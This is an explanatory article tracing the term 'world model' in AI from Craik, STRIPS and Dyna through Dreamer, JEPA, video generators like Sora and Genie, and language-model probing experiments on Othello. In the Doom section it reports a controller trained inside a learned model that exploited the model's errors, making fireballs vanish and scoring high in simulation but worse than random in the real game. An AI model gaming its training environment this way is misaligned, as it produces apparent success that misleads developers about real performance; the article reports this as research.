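# "World model" in AI: the history of the term and its different meanings

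## Where does the term "world model" come from, and what did it first mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a "world model" is a stand-in for some part of the world that a machine, an animal or a person can consult instead of the real thing. People use the term for quite different objects. A robotics engineer who says "the robot tried the grasp in its world model before it moved its arm" might mean a program that predicts the result of a movement. A game designer who says "I spent an hour walking around a world model of a harbour town" might mean a computer-generated place. Journalists often use the term for the whole range. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported together on World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded to give AI a richer sense of three-dimensional space, and AMI Labs, which Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun launched to get past the limits of language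 models.

A few terms help distinguish the senses of "world model". An *agent* is anything that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a robot and a room with a box in it. The *state* is how things are at a given moment, such as the robot being by the door and the box by the window. An *observation* is what the agent perceives of the state, such as a camera image in which a table hides the box. An *action* is what the agent does, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The *transition function*, written p(s′|s, a), gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s.

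Much of the early history of the term "world model" is a gradual shift in meaning from state descriptions to rules of change. A *state description*, such as "robot by the door, box by the window", records only a single moment. A *transition function* is a rule for what happens next, and does not record where the box is.

### Craik's small-scale model

Histories of the term usually begin with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who died in 1945 at age 31. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument* credits him with writing the template for today's systems in a single paragraph. That paragraph concludes a chapter-long argument about what thinking is.

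Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the power of thought to predict events. An engineer can work out that a bridge will carry a train without building the bridge and waiting to see. Craik splits such a prediction into three steps:

1. The engineer translates the external process into words, numbers or other symbols.
2. By reasoning, the engineer gets from those symbols to further symbols.
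3. The engineer translates the result back, by building to the design or by recognising that the prediction has come true.

Machines can do this too, and Craik's best example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. The tide at a port is close to a sum of regular oscillations, h(t) = Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + φᵢ). Kelvin's machine reproduced each oscillation with pulleys and added up their motions, so that the total followed the height of the water. Although pulleys look nothing like a tide, Craik counts the machine as a model because it has "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", meaning only that it works in the same way in whatever respects matter at the moment. A model is also cheaper and faster to test than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tried out their plans on a small hull in a tank instead of on full-size ships.

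Craik then proposes that nervous systems work like this. Sense organs turn outside events into patterns of nerve activity, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. An animal that carried "a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrived. Because the model includes the animal's own actions, the animal can use it to compare one course of action with another, whereas a tide predictor only forecasts something its owner cannot change. This is why modern readers see p(s′|s, a) in the passage.

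They read a good deal into Craik. He gives no probabilities and no account of how the model gets into the head, and he describes the physiological evidence as scanty. He also warns that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. He never uses the phrase "world model" in the chapter. Craik is a source for the idea, but his version combines two things that later writers separate: a structure inside the head that mirrors something outside it, and a device for trying out actions.

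### Minsky's observer and the regulator theorem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, cited Craik and gave his own definition. *Matter, Mind and Models* defines an object A* as a model of an object A, to an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions that interest B about A. Minsky insists that the observer is part of the relation. A floor plan with the box marked on it is a model of the room for someone who asks where the box is, but not for someone who asks whether the robot is strong enough to push it. If Minsky is right, we can't say whether a system has a model of the world until we specify which questions the model should help answer.

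When a person answers questions about the world, the observer attributes the answers to some internal mechanism, which Minsky calls W*. He does not expect anyone to find W* as a separate region of the brain or of a machine, because some of the knowledge is used in encoding the questions and interpreting the answers. He thinks W* has roughly two parts, one for mechanical and geometrical matters and one for goals, meanings and social life. The term appears here in the section heading, "Dimorphism of our World Models", and further on Minsky writes of "our personal world models".

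The paper dates from 1965, and the phrase probably does too. But the online text includes "editorial simplifications" that Minsky made in 1995, and the abstract of his March 1965 memo does not contain the phrase. Checking the printed 1965 conference proceedings would settle the question.

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People often cite the title as though it were the theorem, but they proved something narrower. A regulator gives a response r to each state s of a system, and s and r together determine an outcome z. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it minimises the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). Suppose a regulator sometimes gives the same state responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common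 lowers the entropy. For example, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while a split of 0.7 and 0.3 has 0.88. A best regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. It could still alternate between responses that have the same outcome, but this adds needless complication, so the simplest best regulator has exactly one response for each state, r = h(s).

In the theorem, "model" means only the function h. If the same response is best in every state, h is constant, and a regulator that observes nothing still counts as a model of its system. The proof does not require a regulator to predict or remember anything.

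John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this complaint in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and offered a repair. His regulator receives only data x that bear on the state, and must compress them into a stored summary before it learns which of many goals it will have to pursue. If the goals are varied enough, a regulator whose summary loses any part of P(s|x), the probability of each state given the data, will do worse on some goal. The smallest summary that keeps all of P(s|x) is then equivalent to that distribution. The word "model" fits this summary much better, though the summary describes how things probably are and not how actions change them. A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues addresses that gap for agents with many goals.

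### STRIPS: a world model for each moment

While Conant and Ashby were writing about regulators, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was trying to get a robot to move boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program and uses "world model" as an ordinary technical term, putting it in quotation marks only once, at the start. A published version followed in 1971.

A STRIPS world model is a set of logical formulas that describe a situation. For example, if the robot is at place a and box B is at place b, the model contains ATR(a) and AT(B,b). Separate *operators* change the model. Each operator has a precondition that must be provable from the current formulas, a delete list of formulas that may stop being true, and an add list of formulas that become true.

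| Step | Precondition | Deleted | Added | World model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | ATR(a), AT(B,b) |
| goto(a,b) | ATR(a) | ATR(a) | ATR(b) | ATR(b), AT(B,b) |
| push(B,b,c) | ATR(b), AT(B,b) | ATR(b), AT(B,b) | ATR(c), AT(B,c) | ATR(c), AT(B,c) |

The program finds this plan by working backward from the goal. A theorem prover first tries to derive AT(B,c) from the starting formulas and fails. STRIPS then searches for an operator whose add list could supply what the proof lacks, and finds push. Push requires the robot to be at b, which is not yet true, so STRIPS searches again and finds goto. Nilsson and Fikes's example is slightly harder, with two objects and a three-step plan, but the method is the same.

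AT(B,b) stays true after the first step, although no rule covers it, because in STRIPS whatever an operator does not mention stays true. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed an explicit axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every step. Researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*.

The table contains three world models, one per row, and STRIPS searches through a "space" of them. This is odd to a present-day reader, since a robot today would have one world model that covers every moment. In STRIPS, a world model is a description of one state, together with general truths that Nilsson and Fikes attach to every model, for instance that an object in one place is not in another. The rules for how the world changes are separate, in operators that a programmer wrote by hand and that always succeed.

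### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot does better to look at it often than to maintain a description of it. Brooks built his robots out of layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors more or less directly to motors, and some of these robots navigated real offices.

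In the box example, if somebody moves the box while the robot is driving from a to b, AT(B,b) becomes false and the rest of the plan no longer works. A robot that looks again before it pushes avoids this problem.

This is a strong objection to a stored state description but a weaker one to Craik's idea, because a robot cannot observe what has not happened yet. Its camera can show that the box is at b now, but not what a push would do. A robot at the top of a staircase would benefit from knowing that before it pushes.

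### The learned rule of 1990

Suppose the robot has tried the push from b to c 100 times and succeeded 80 times. The simplest way to learn from this is to use the observed frequencies as probabilities, so p(box at c | robot and box at b, push) = 80/100 = 0.8, and the probability that nothing moves is 0.2. These estimates form a *learned dynamics model*, an approximation of the transition function that is learned from data and used to choose or practise actions. STRIPS did not represent such probabilities. The robot can use the model to compare plans it has never carried out. For example, a plan that allows one retry should succeed with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

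That figure assumes the two attempts are independent. If all 20 failures happened on days when the box was full, a second push on such a day will also fail, so retrying adds nothing to the 0.8. The accuracy of a learned rule of change depends on how states are described. Here the description leaves out what is in the box, so we can't tell from the tally whether the failures follow this pattern.

By 1990 researchers were using "world model" for learned rules of this kind. Richard Sutton's paper for that year's NIPS conference on neural networks, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of systems that use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Dyna's world model is a learned imitation of how the real world responds to a single action. Given a state and an action, it outputs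 the next state and a reward.

A Dyna system plans and learns by the same procedure, run on imagined or real experience. At each step, it uses its policy to pick an action in state x, and gets a next state y and a reward r from either the real world or the model. If the experience was real, the system also corrects the model. It then moves e(x), its estimate of how good state x is, towards r + γe(y), where γ is a discount on later rewards. Finally, it makes the action more or less likely in future, depending on whether the result was better or worse than expected.

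Sutton tried this on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With no imagined steps, the system improved slowly, because it learned only the last move from its first trip to the goal and about one more move from each later trip. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. The maze was small enough to store in tables, and the system always knew which square it was in, so the result does little more than demonstrate the principle.

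At the same conference, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) used the phrase in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* for a model that their system learned by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A second network proposed a plan, which the system then improved by gradient descent through "a chain of world models". They applied the method to a robotics task and to balancing a pole.

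Dyna also contains an answer to Brooks, although Sutton's paper does not cite him. The policy is a set of fast reactions to the current state, so the agent never has to stop and consult a plan, and the model improves those reactions in the background. Sutton also tested what happens when the model becomes outdated. After 1,000 steps he blocked the short path through a maze and opened a longer one. The version of Dyna from the first experiment got almost no further reward. Two versions that used a different learning rule, Q-learning, found the new path after about 800 steps. In another test he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact, and only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried lately discovered it. Because that version kept exploring, it received slightly less reward as long as nothing changed. Brooks was right that models go out of date, but an agent can still keep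 one if it gives up a little reward to check for changes.

### Did Schmidhuber introduce the term?

Writers often credit Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, with introducing the term "world model" to machine learning in 1990. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) encourages this view by describing a pair of networks from that year, a controller C that acts and a "world model M" that predicts how the environment will react. C earns a reward whenever M is wrong.

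Schmidhuber's conference papers of 1990 use different wording. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, written for the same NIPS meeting at which Sutton and Thrun and colleagues used "world model", describes a "model network". This network learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including signals for pain and pleasure, and the controller then learned by passing its errors back through these predictions. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, from a summer school, also uses "model network", and the abstract of a June paper, *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, has "a differentiable model of the environmental dynamics". Schmidhuber switched to "world model" a year later in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), where he remarked that such predictors "often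 are called 'adaptive world models'", which suggests that he did not coin the term.

According to DeSegur, Schmidhuber wrote in March 2026 that his February 1990 technical report, *Making the World Differentiable* (FKI-126-90), was the first paper to use "world model" for a neural network that predicts. This claim is narrower than the popular one, and the NIPS papers cannot refute it because they came out later. But Schmidhuber cites FKI-126-90 in his NIPS reference list as a revised and extended version of the February report. A copy containing the phrase therefore proves that he used it in February only if that copy is the February text.

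The phrase "world model" was routine in STRIPS twenty years before the popular account says it originated, so that account is wrong for AI in general. It is doubtful at best for machine learning, because several groups were using the phrase by the end of 1990, and Sutton traces the idea of adding such a model to a reinforcement learner back to work from 1981. Whether Schmidhuber was the first to apply the phrase to a neural network is unsettled and depends on the wording of one report.

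Nobody in the dispute claims to have invented the underlying idea. In a 2026 exchange that DeSegur quotes, LeCun wrote "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen", and pointed to the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s. In the summer-school paper, Schmidhuber presented his method as an extension of work by Paul Werbos, Michael Jordan, Bernard Widrow and others.

In the 1970s, "world model" also referred to computer simulations of global population, industry and resources, such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That use is unrelated to the AI term. The AI research from 1990 reached a wide audience much later, through a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber. Fortune traces many of today's efforts to that paper.

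## What is a world model in reinforcement learning and in video generation?

Sutton's Dyna learned a maze of 54 squares and always knew which square it was in. An agent that sees through a camera has a harder problem, because it receives thousands of pixels and must work out from them what is going on. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber, in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, split such an agent into three parts:

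1. An encoder, V, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, the code z. It learns this together with a decoder that has to rebuild the frame from z.
2. A recurrent network, M, carries a memory h from one moment to the next. It predicts the next code from the current code, the current action and h. The prediction is a probability distribution, P(z′|z, a, h), which resembles the transition function p(s′|s, a) with the code and the memory in place of the state.
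3. A controller, C, chooses the action from z and h.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random actions, trained V on the frames and then M on the codes, and then looked for a good C. C had just 867 adjustable numbers in the first experiment, so they could use an evolutionary method that tries many variants and favours those that earn the most reward.

That experiment used a car-racing game, which counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 trials. When C received only z, it scored 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. When it also received h, it scored 906, against 838 for the best earlier entry on the game's leaderboard. C learned in the game itself and never used M to look ahead. M helped because a memory that is good for predicting the next frame also contains information about where the car is heading. This memory served as an *internal representation*, a structure inside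 a network that corresponds to something outside it and affects what the network does.

### High scores in the model, low scores in the game

In the second experiment, C trained entirely inside M. The game was a version of Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The game counts as solved at a score above 750. M also predicted whether the agent would die at the next step, so it could replace the game completely.

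Ha and Schmidhuber varied M's *temperature*, τ, which sets how random its predictions are. For each setting, they trained a controller inside the model and then tested it in the real game.

| Temperature τ | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
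| Random actions | – | 210 |

At τ = 0.10, M was almost deterministic and its simulated monsters never fired. Any policy could survive there, so C did not learn to dodge, and in the real game it scored slightly lower than random actions.

C also exploited the model more actively. In early runs, Ha and Schmidhuber saw it move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made a fireball disappear while it was forming. Neither trick works in the real game. M had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations unlike those it had seen, and a search for high scores tends to find situations where the model errs in the agent's favour. C could also read M's memory, like a player who can see a game engine's internal variables.

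More randomness makes these tricks less dependable, so the score in the real game rises with τ until the game inside the model becomes too hard to learn from. In the first four rows of the table, controllers that score higher inside the model score lower in the real game, so a developer who saw only the scores inside the model would pick the worst controller.

### What does the model have to predict?

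V has to record enough to redraw the whole frame, whether or not the details matter to the task. In Doom it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, but in the racing game it missed road tiles that did matter.

A network can make its predictions in a *latent state*, a compressed numerical summary of observations. If training only rewards latent states that are easy to predict, the encoder can output the same numbers for every frame. The predictions are then perfect but contain no information. Researchers call this *collapse*, and three well-known kinds of learned dynamics model prevent it in different ways.

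**Dreamer** still has to reconstruct the observation. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a recurrent network first predicts the new latent state from its memory of past states and actions. The encoder then computes the latent state from the actual image. Training moves the prediction towards the computed state and, with a tenth of the weight, the computed state towards the prediction. A decoder must also recover the image and the reward, so a latent state that is the same for every frame would perform badly.

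The agent practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps, much as Dyna did. When it acts, it follows its learned policy without looking ahead. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's M, Dreamer's model keeps learning from new experience while the policy improves, which can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations. These results are strong evidence that a learned dynamics model can help an agent act in many settings.

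**MuZero**, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, uses its latent state to predict only three things: the next reward, the value of the position (the total reward the agent can expect from there), and the policy (which moves look promising). It does not reconstruct the observation. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. It matched DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn the consequences of the rules, which AlphaZero was given.

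This training does not require the latent state to show where the pieces are. Similarly, if a robot earns reward only for getting a box to the window, its model does not have to record the box's colour, and will be little help if someone later asks the robot for the red box.

**JEPA** (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which LeCun proposed in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, predicts latent states rather than pixels or rewards. One encoder turns the present observation into a latent state, another does the same for the future observation, and a predictor estimates the second state from the first. LeCun argues that much of the future is both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and that a model that must produce every pixel wastes computation on it.

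*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from New York University, LeCun's company AMI Labs and other institutions, stacks several such models in a hierarchy. Each model predicts in steps twice as long as those of the model below. The training error at each level is the squared distance ‖F(z, a) − z′‖² between the predicted and actual next latent states. An added penalty prevents collapse by pushing the latent states toward a bell-curve distribution in every direction.

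To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. The top level searches for a few long steps that are predicted to end close to the goal, and the first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The lowest level outputs motor commands. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The higher levels kept information about the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

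Zhang and colleagues also tested why this helps. A single-level planner that measured its distance to the goal in the third level's latent space succeeded in only 22% of trials, so a better measure of distance explains little of the gain on its own. A three-level system that used the same latent space at every level did about half as well as the full version, so breaking the route into shorter stages doesn't explain the whole gain either. But the three-level version did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

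Recordings of real robots exposed a weakness in the idea. The rooms differed from one recording to the next, and the encoder learned to keep the background, which is easy to predict, and discard the robot's arm. Planning performance fell to zero. A model that keeps whatever is predictable may therefore spend capacity on irrelevant details such as brick walls, as a model that reconstructs the whole image does. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring the network to recover the action from two successive latent states. They scored the resulting plans by how closely the planned movements matched a human operator's, without running them on a robot.

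Planning is much faster when a model doesn't generate pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier JEPA system, plans an action in about 16 seconds, while planning with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions.

### From prediction to explorable video

Ha and Schmidhuber noted that people could also play inside their model of Doom. The same network is a learned dynamics model when the controller C trains in it and a *world simulator* when a person plays in it. A world simulator is a system that produces an environment, as video or 3D geometry, for people or programs to use.

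OpenAI brought this second sense to wide attention in February 2024 with Sora, which generated videos up to a minute long from written prompts. Its technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, described scaling up such models as a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. The main evidence was that objects in the videos often kept their shape as the camera moved and were still there after being hidden from view. The report also described failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly.

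Sora's users could describe a scene but could not act in it. Suppose someone films many robots, each next to a box. In 70% of the clips the robot pushes the box, and a push moves it 80% of the time. A model that predicts from the video alone should give the box a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of moving. This forecast is correct for the footage, but it doesn't help a robot choose an action, because the chance is 80% if the robot pushes and 0% if it does not. A model can predict these two outcomes separately only if it takes the action as an input. Even then, the 80% may be too high for boxes in general, for example if the operators pushed only boxes they knew to be light.

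Most video on the internet comes without a record of anyone's actions. The first Genie model, which Jake Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, inferred actions from videos of two-dimensional platform games. One network compared successive frames and assigned each change one of eight codes, which often corresponded to moves such as "left" or "jump". A second network learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and one of these codes. A player could then control the game by choosing the codes.

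Genie 2 extended the approach to three-dimensional scenes, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a source of endless new worlds for training and testing agents. Genie 3 followed in 2025 and ran in real time. On October 27, 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a version with sound and more natural human movement. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details and objects can drift.

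Users of Genie 4 can also type commands that change the weather or add a character, which no agent inside the scene could do. These commands make the system more useful to a film-maker but no better at predicting what a robot's push would do. In Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan and passes its steps to Genie 4 as captions. A caption such as "pick up the cup" nearly states the result, whereas a motor command does not specify whether the grip will hold.

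### Does realistic video mean accurate prediction?

A viewer watching a block slide down a ramp can see whether the motion looks natural, but cannot tell whether the speed is right without knowing the scale, slope and friction. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by putting two objects in each scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down equally steep ramps of the same material, they must arrive together, whatever the scale or frame rate.

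They applied the idea to eight phenomena, including falling, bouncing and swinging. They filmed real experiments, edited some of the opening frames to vary the setting, and ended up with 529 scenes. Six video generators each received an opening frame and a written prompt and had to continue the scene. For most phenomena, the score compares two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

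A perfect match scores 1. If one block arrives after 1.0 seconds and the other after 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8.

The best generator, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.419 and the worst 0.148, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. The two scales are not comparable, but generators with nearly equal visual quality differed widely in their physics. Scores also varied widely between phenomena. Google's Omni scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks and 0.295 on falling objects. Two of the eight phenomena use a different score, the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther, and no generator got above 0.25 on either. Without those two, the best average would be about 0.52.

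Thozhiyoor and colleagues first removed clips in which even the basic motion was wrong, which favors the generators, but some low scores may come from objects that vanish or deform rather than from bad physics. Other tests had similar results. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), which used generated scenes in which physics matters, experts found a visible physical error in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. On the older benchmark that *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) revises, realism was largely independent of physical accuracy.

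The developers' best reply is that a simulator can be useful without getting the physics exactly right. Google DeepMind's robotics team made this case in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), before *Principia* appeared. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the next images from four cameras, given the current images and the robot's next poses. A robot policy could then act in the generated video, using the predicted images to choose each new action.

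The team compared eight policies on five tasks and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator underestimated success rates but ranked the policies accurately. It also ranked four kinds of change to the scene by how much they hurt a policy, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with real props. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that such systems help to rank policies, although their predicted success rates do not always match reality.

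This is good enough for some purposes. If the true success rates of two policies are 80% and 50%, a simulator that predicts 50% and 30% still identifies the better one. But the method is fairly limited. The episodes lasted eight seconds, people had to score the videos, contact with small objects was unreliable, and in one clip an object appeared from nowhere.

The policies had also learned from recordings of real robots, so they had not been optimized to do well in the simulator. In the Doom experiment, where the controller trained inside the model, the ranking was reversed. The robotics result therefore supports using video generators to test policies trained elsewhere, but gives much less support to training policies inside them.

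### Renderers, simulators and planners

In June 2026, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs tried to clarify the terminology with *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, which divides world models into three kinds by what they output. A *renderer* outputs observations as pixels for people to look at. A *simulator* outputs the state of a world in a form that people and programs can compute with. A *planner* outputs actions.

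The distinction between renderers and simulators is useful because it separates video that looks right from a representation that a program can measure and test. World Labs applies it to its own work too, listing its real-time video system RTFM as a renderer alongside Genie 3.

The third category is harder to defend. World Labs places the original definition of "world model" in the tradition of reinforcement learning, but that tradition calls something that takes in observations and outputs actions a policy. Sutton kept Dyna's policy separate from its world model, and Ha and Schmidhuber kept C separate from M. Some planners, such as H-JEPA, do contain a learned dynamics model. Others go directly from camera images and an instruction to motor commands without explicitly predicting what will happen, and a definition of "world model" that includes them would also include the robots that Brooks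 built to work without a world model.

The latent states of Dreamer, MuZero and JEPA also do not fit naturally into this division, because they are neither pictures for people to look at nor scene descriptions that other software can use. World Labs would presumably classify each whole agent as a planner, which leaves the predictive part without its own category.

"Simulator" is a loose term here as well. World Labs asks for a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation. Because of the "or", a three-dimensional scene in which nothing can move would qualify, which in STRIPS terms is a state description without operators.

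World Labs calls simulators the most consequential of the three kinds, and it has a commercial interest in that ranking. Its product Marble generates three-dimensional scenes that customers can export to other software, so it counts as a simulator if accurate geometry is enough. Other companies also favour definitions that suit what they build. Google DeepMind describes Genie 4 as "world simulation", although World Labs classed its predecessor as a renderer. Zhang and colleagues, several of them at AMI Labs, write that world models learn an environment's dynamics "so that an agent can predict, understand, and plan". That definition fits JEPA well but excludes a generated landscape that people only walk around in.

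## What does it mean to say that a language model has a world model?

A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. In a remark quoted in Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that a network trained this way "is learning a world model", because text is a projection of the world. He said the network acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. LeCun disagrees. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. In a 2022 survey, researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

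This dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Sutskever is describing an internal representation. LeCun uses the term as reinforcement-learning researchers do, for something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A network could have the representation Sutskever describes without being able to make such predictions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the term differently, to mean "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world (quoted in Worden, 2026, *AI and World Models*). In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he gives the example of Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which updated its world model after every move. The list of formulas in STRIPS would also count as a world model by this definition, although it contains no rules for how the world changes.

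The two sides also disagree about the facts. Sutskever's side expects training to produce structure coherent enough to work in unfamiliar situations. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* sides with the sceptics, who think that language models learn "bags of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb that suit particular cases and may contradict each other. Experiments can help settle this, but they can't easily show what text alone can teach, because leading companies now also train their models on images and video.

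### Which questions can the model answer?

Minsky held that something is a model only with respect to the questions it helps someone answer. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, applies a similar test to language models. His *Language Models as World Models* (2024) compares several models of the solar system, and Mitchell adds the look-up table from one of Andreas's blog posts.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
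|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question whose answer someone has stored | Any other question |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will the planets be tomorrow? |
| Orrery (a clockwork model with a crank) | When will the planets next line up? | What if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Simulator | What if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Anything that depends on what it leaves out |

A map describes a state. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, also shows how the state changes, but the rule for that change is built into its gears, so changing the Sun's mass would require rebuilding the machine. A simulator calculates the planets' motion from forces and can start from conditions that have never occurred.

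In August 2024, Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries. He thought they might get further if they could use tools or work through a problem in writing before answering, which leading models now do routinely. A model's rank can therefore depend on how much work it may do before answering. It can also vary by subject, so whether the model has a world model can only be answered for a particular subject and set of questions.

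### How a probe works

One way to look for an internal representation is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a network's internal activity. Andreas describes a test with short texts about beakers of coloured liquid, such as an instruction to pour the green beaker into the second one:

1. The researchers collect texts for which they know the contents of every beaker at every point.
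2. They run the texts through a language model, without changing the model, and record its internal activity.
3. They train a probe to predict the contents of the beakers from that activity.
4. They test the probe on new texts.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful probe could compute the contents of the beakers itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. It is usually *linear*, meaning that it only adds up weighted signals.

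The probe got about 75% of the beakers exactly right, but assuming that nothing ever changes gets 63%. Other researchers later found that a system could do nearly as well as the probe mainly by noting the text's instructions to empty particular beakers.

Even a perfect probe only shows that the information is present. Suppose one half of a network's activity records what is in the beakers, but the network computes its next word from the other half. The probe would succeed even though the record has no effect on what the network writes. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers *intervene*. They alter the activity so that the probe reads a different fact, then check whether the output changes to match.

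### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next square.

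The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for a linear probe on a control network with random weights. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 26% on the control network.

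In the most important step, the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The average was 0.06 even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore uses its record of the board to choose moves.

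A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the code was simpler than it had seemed. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The first linear probe had failed because it was trained to read black and white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for color must combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, in a way that a weighted sum cannot. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read "mine" and "yours" instead, it was right up to 99.6% of the time, and they could edit the network's record of the board by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activity.

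Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

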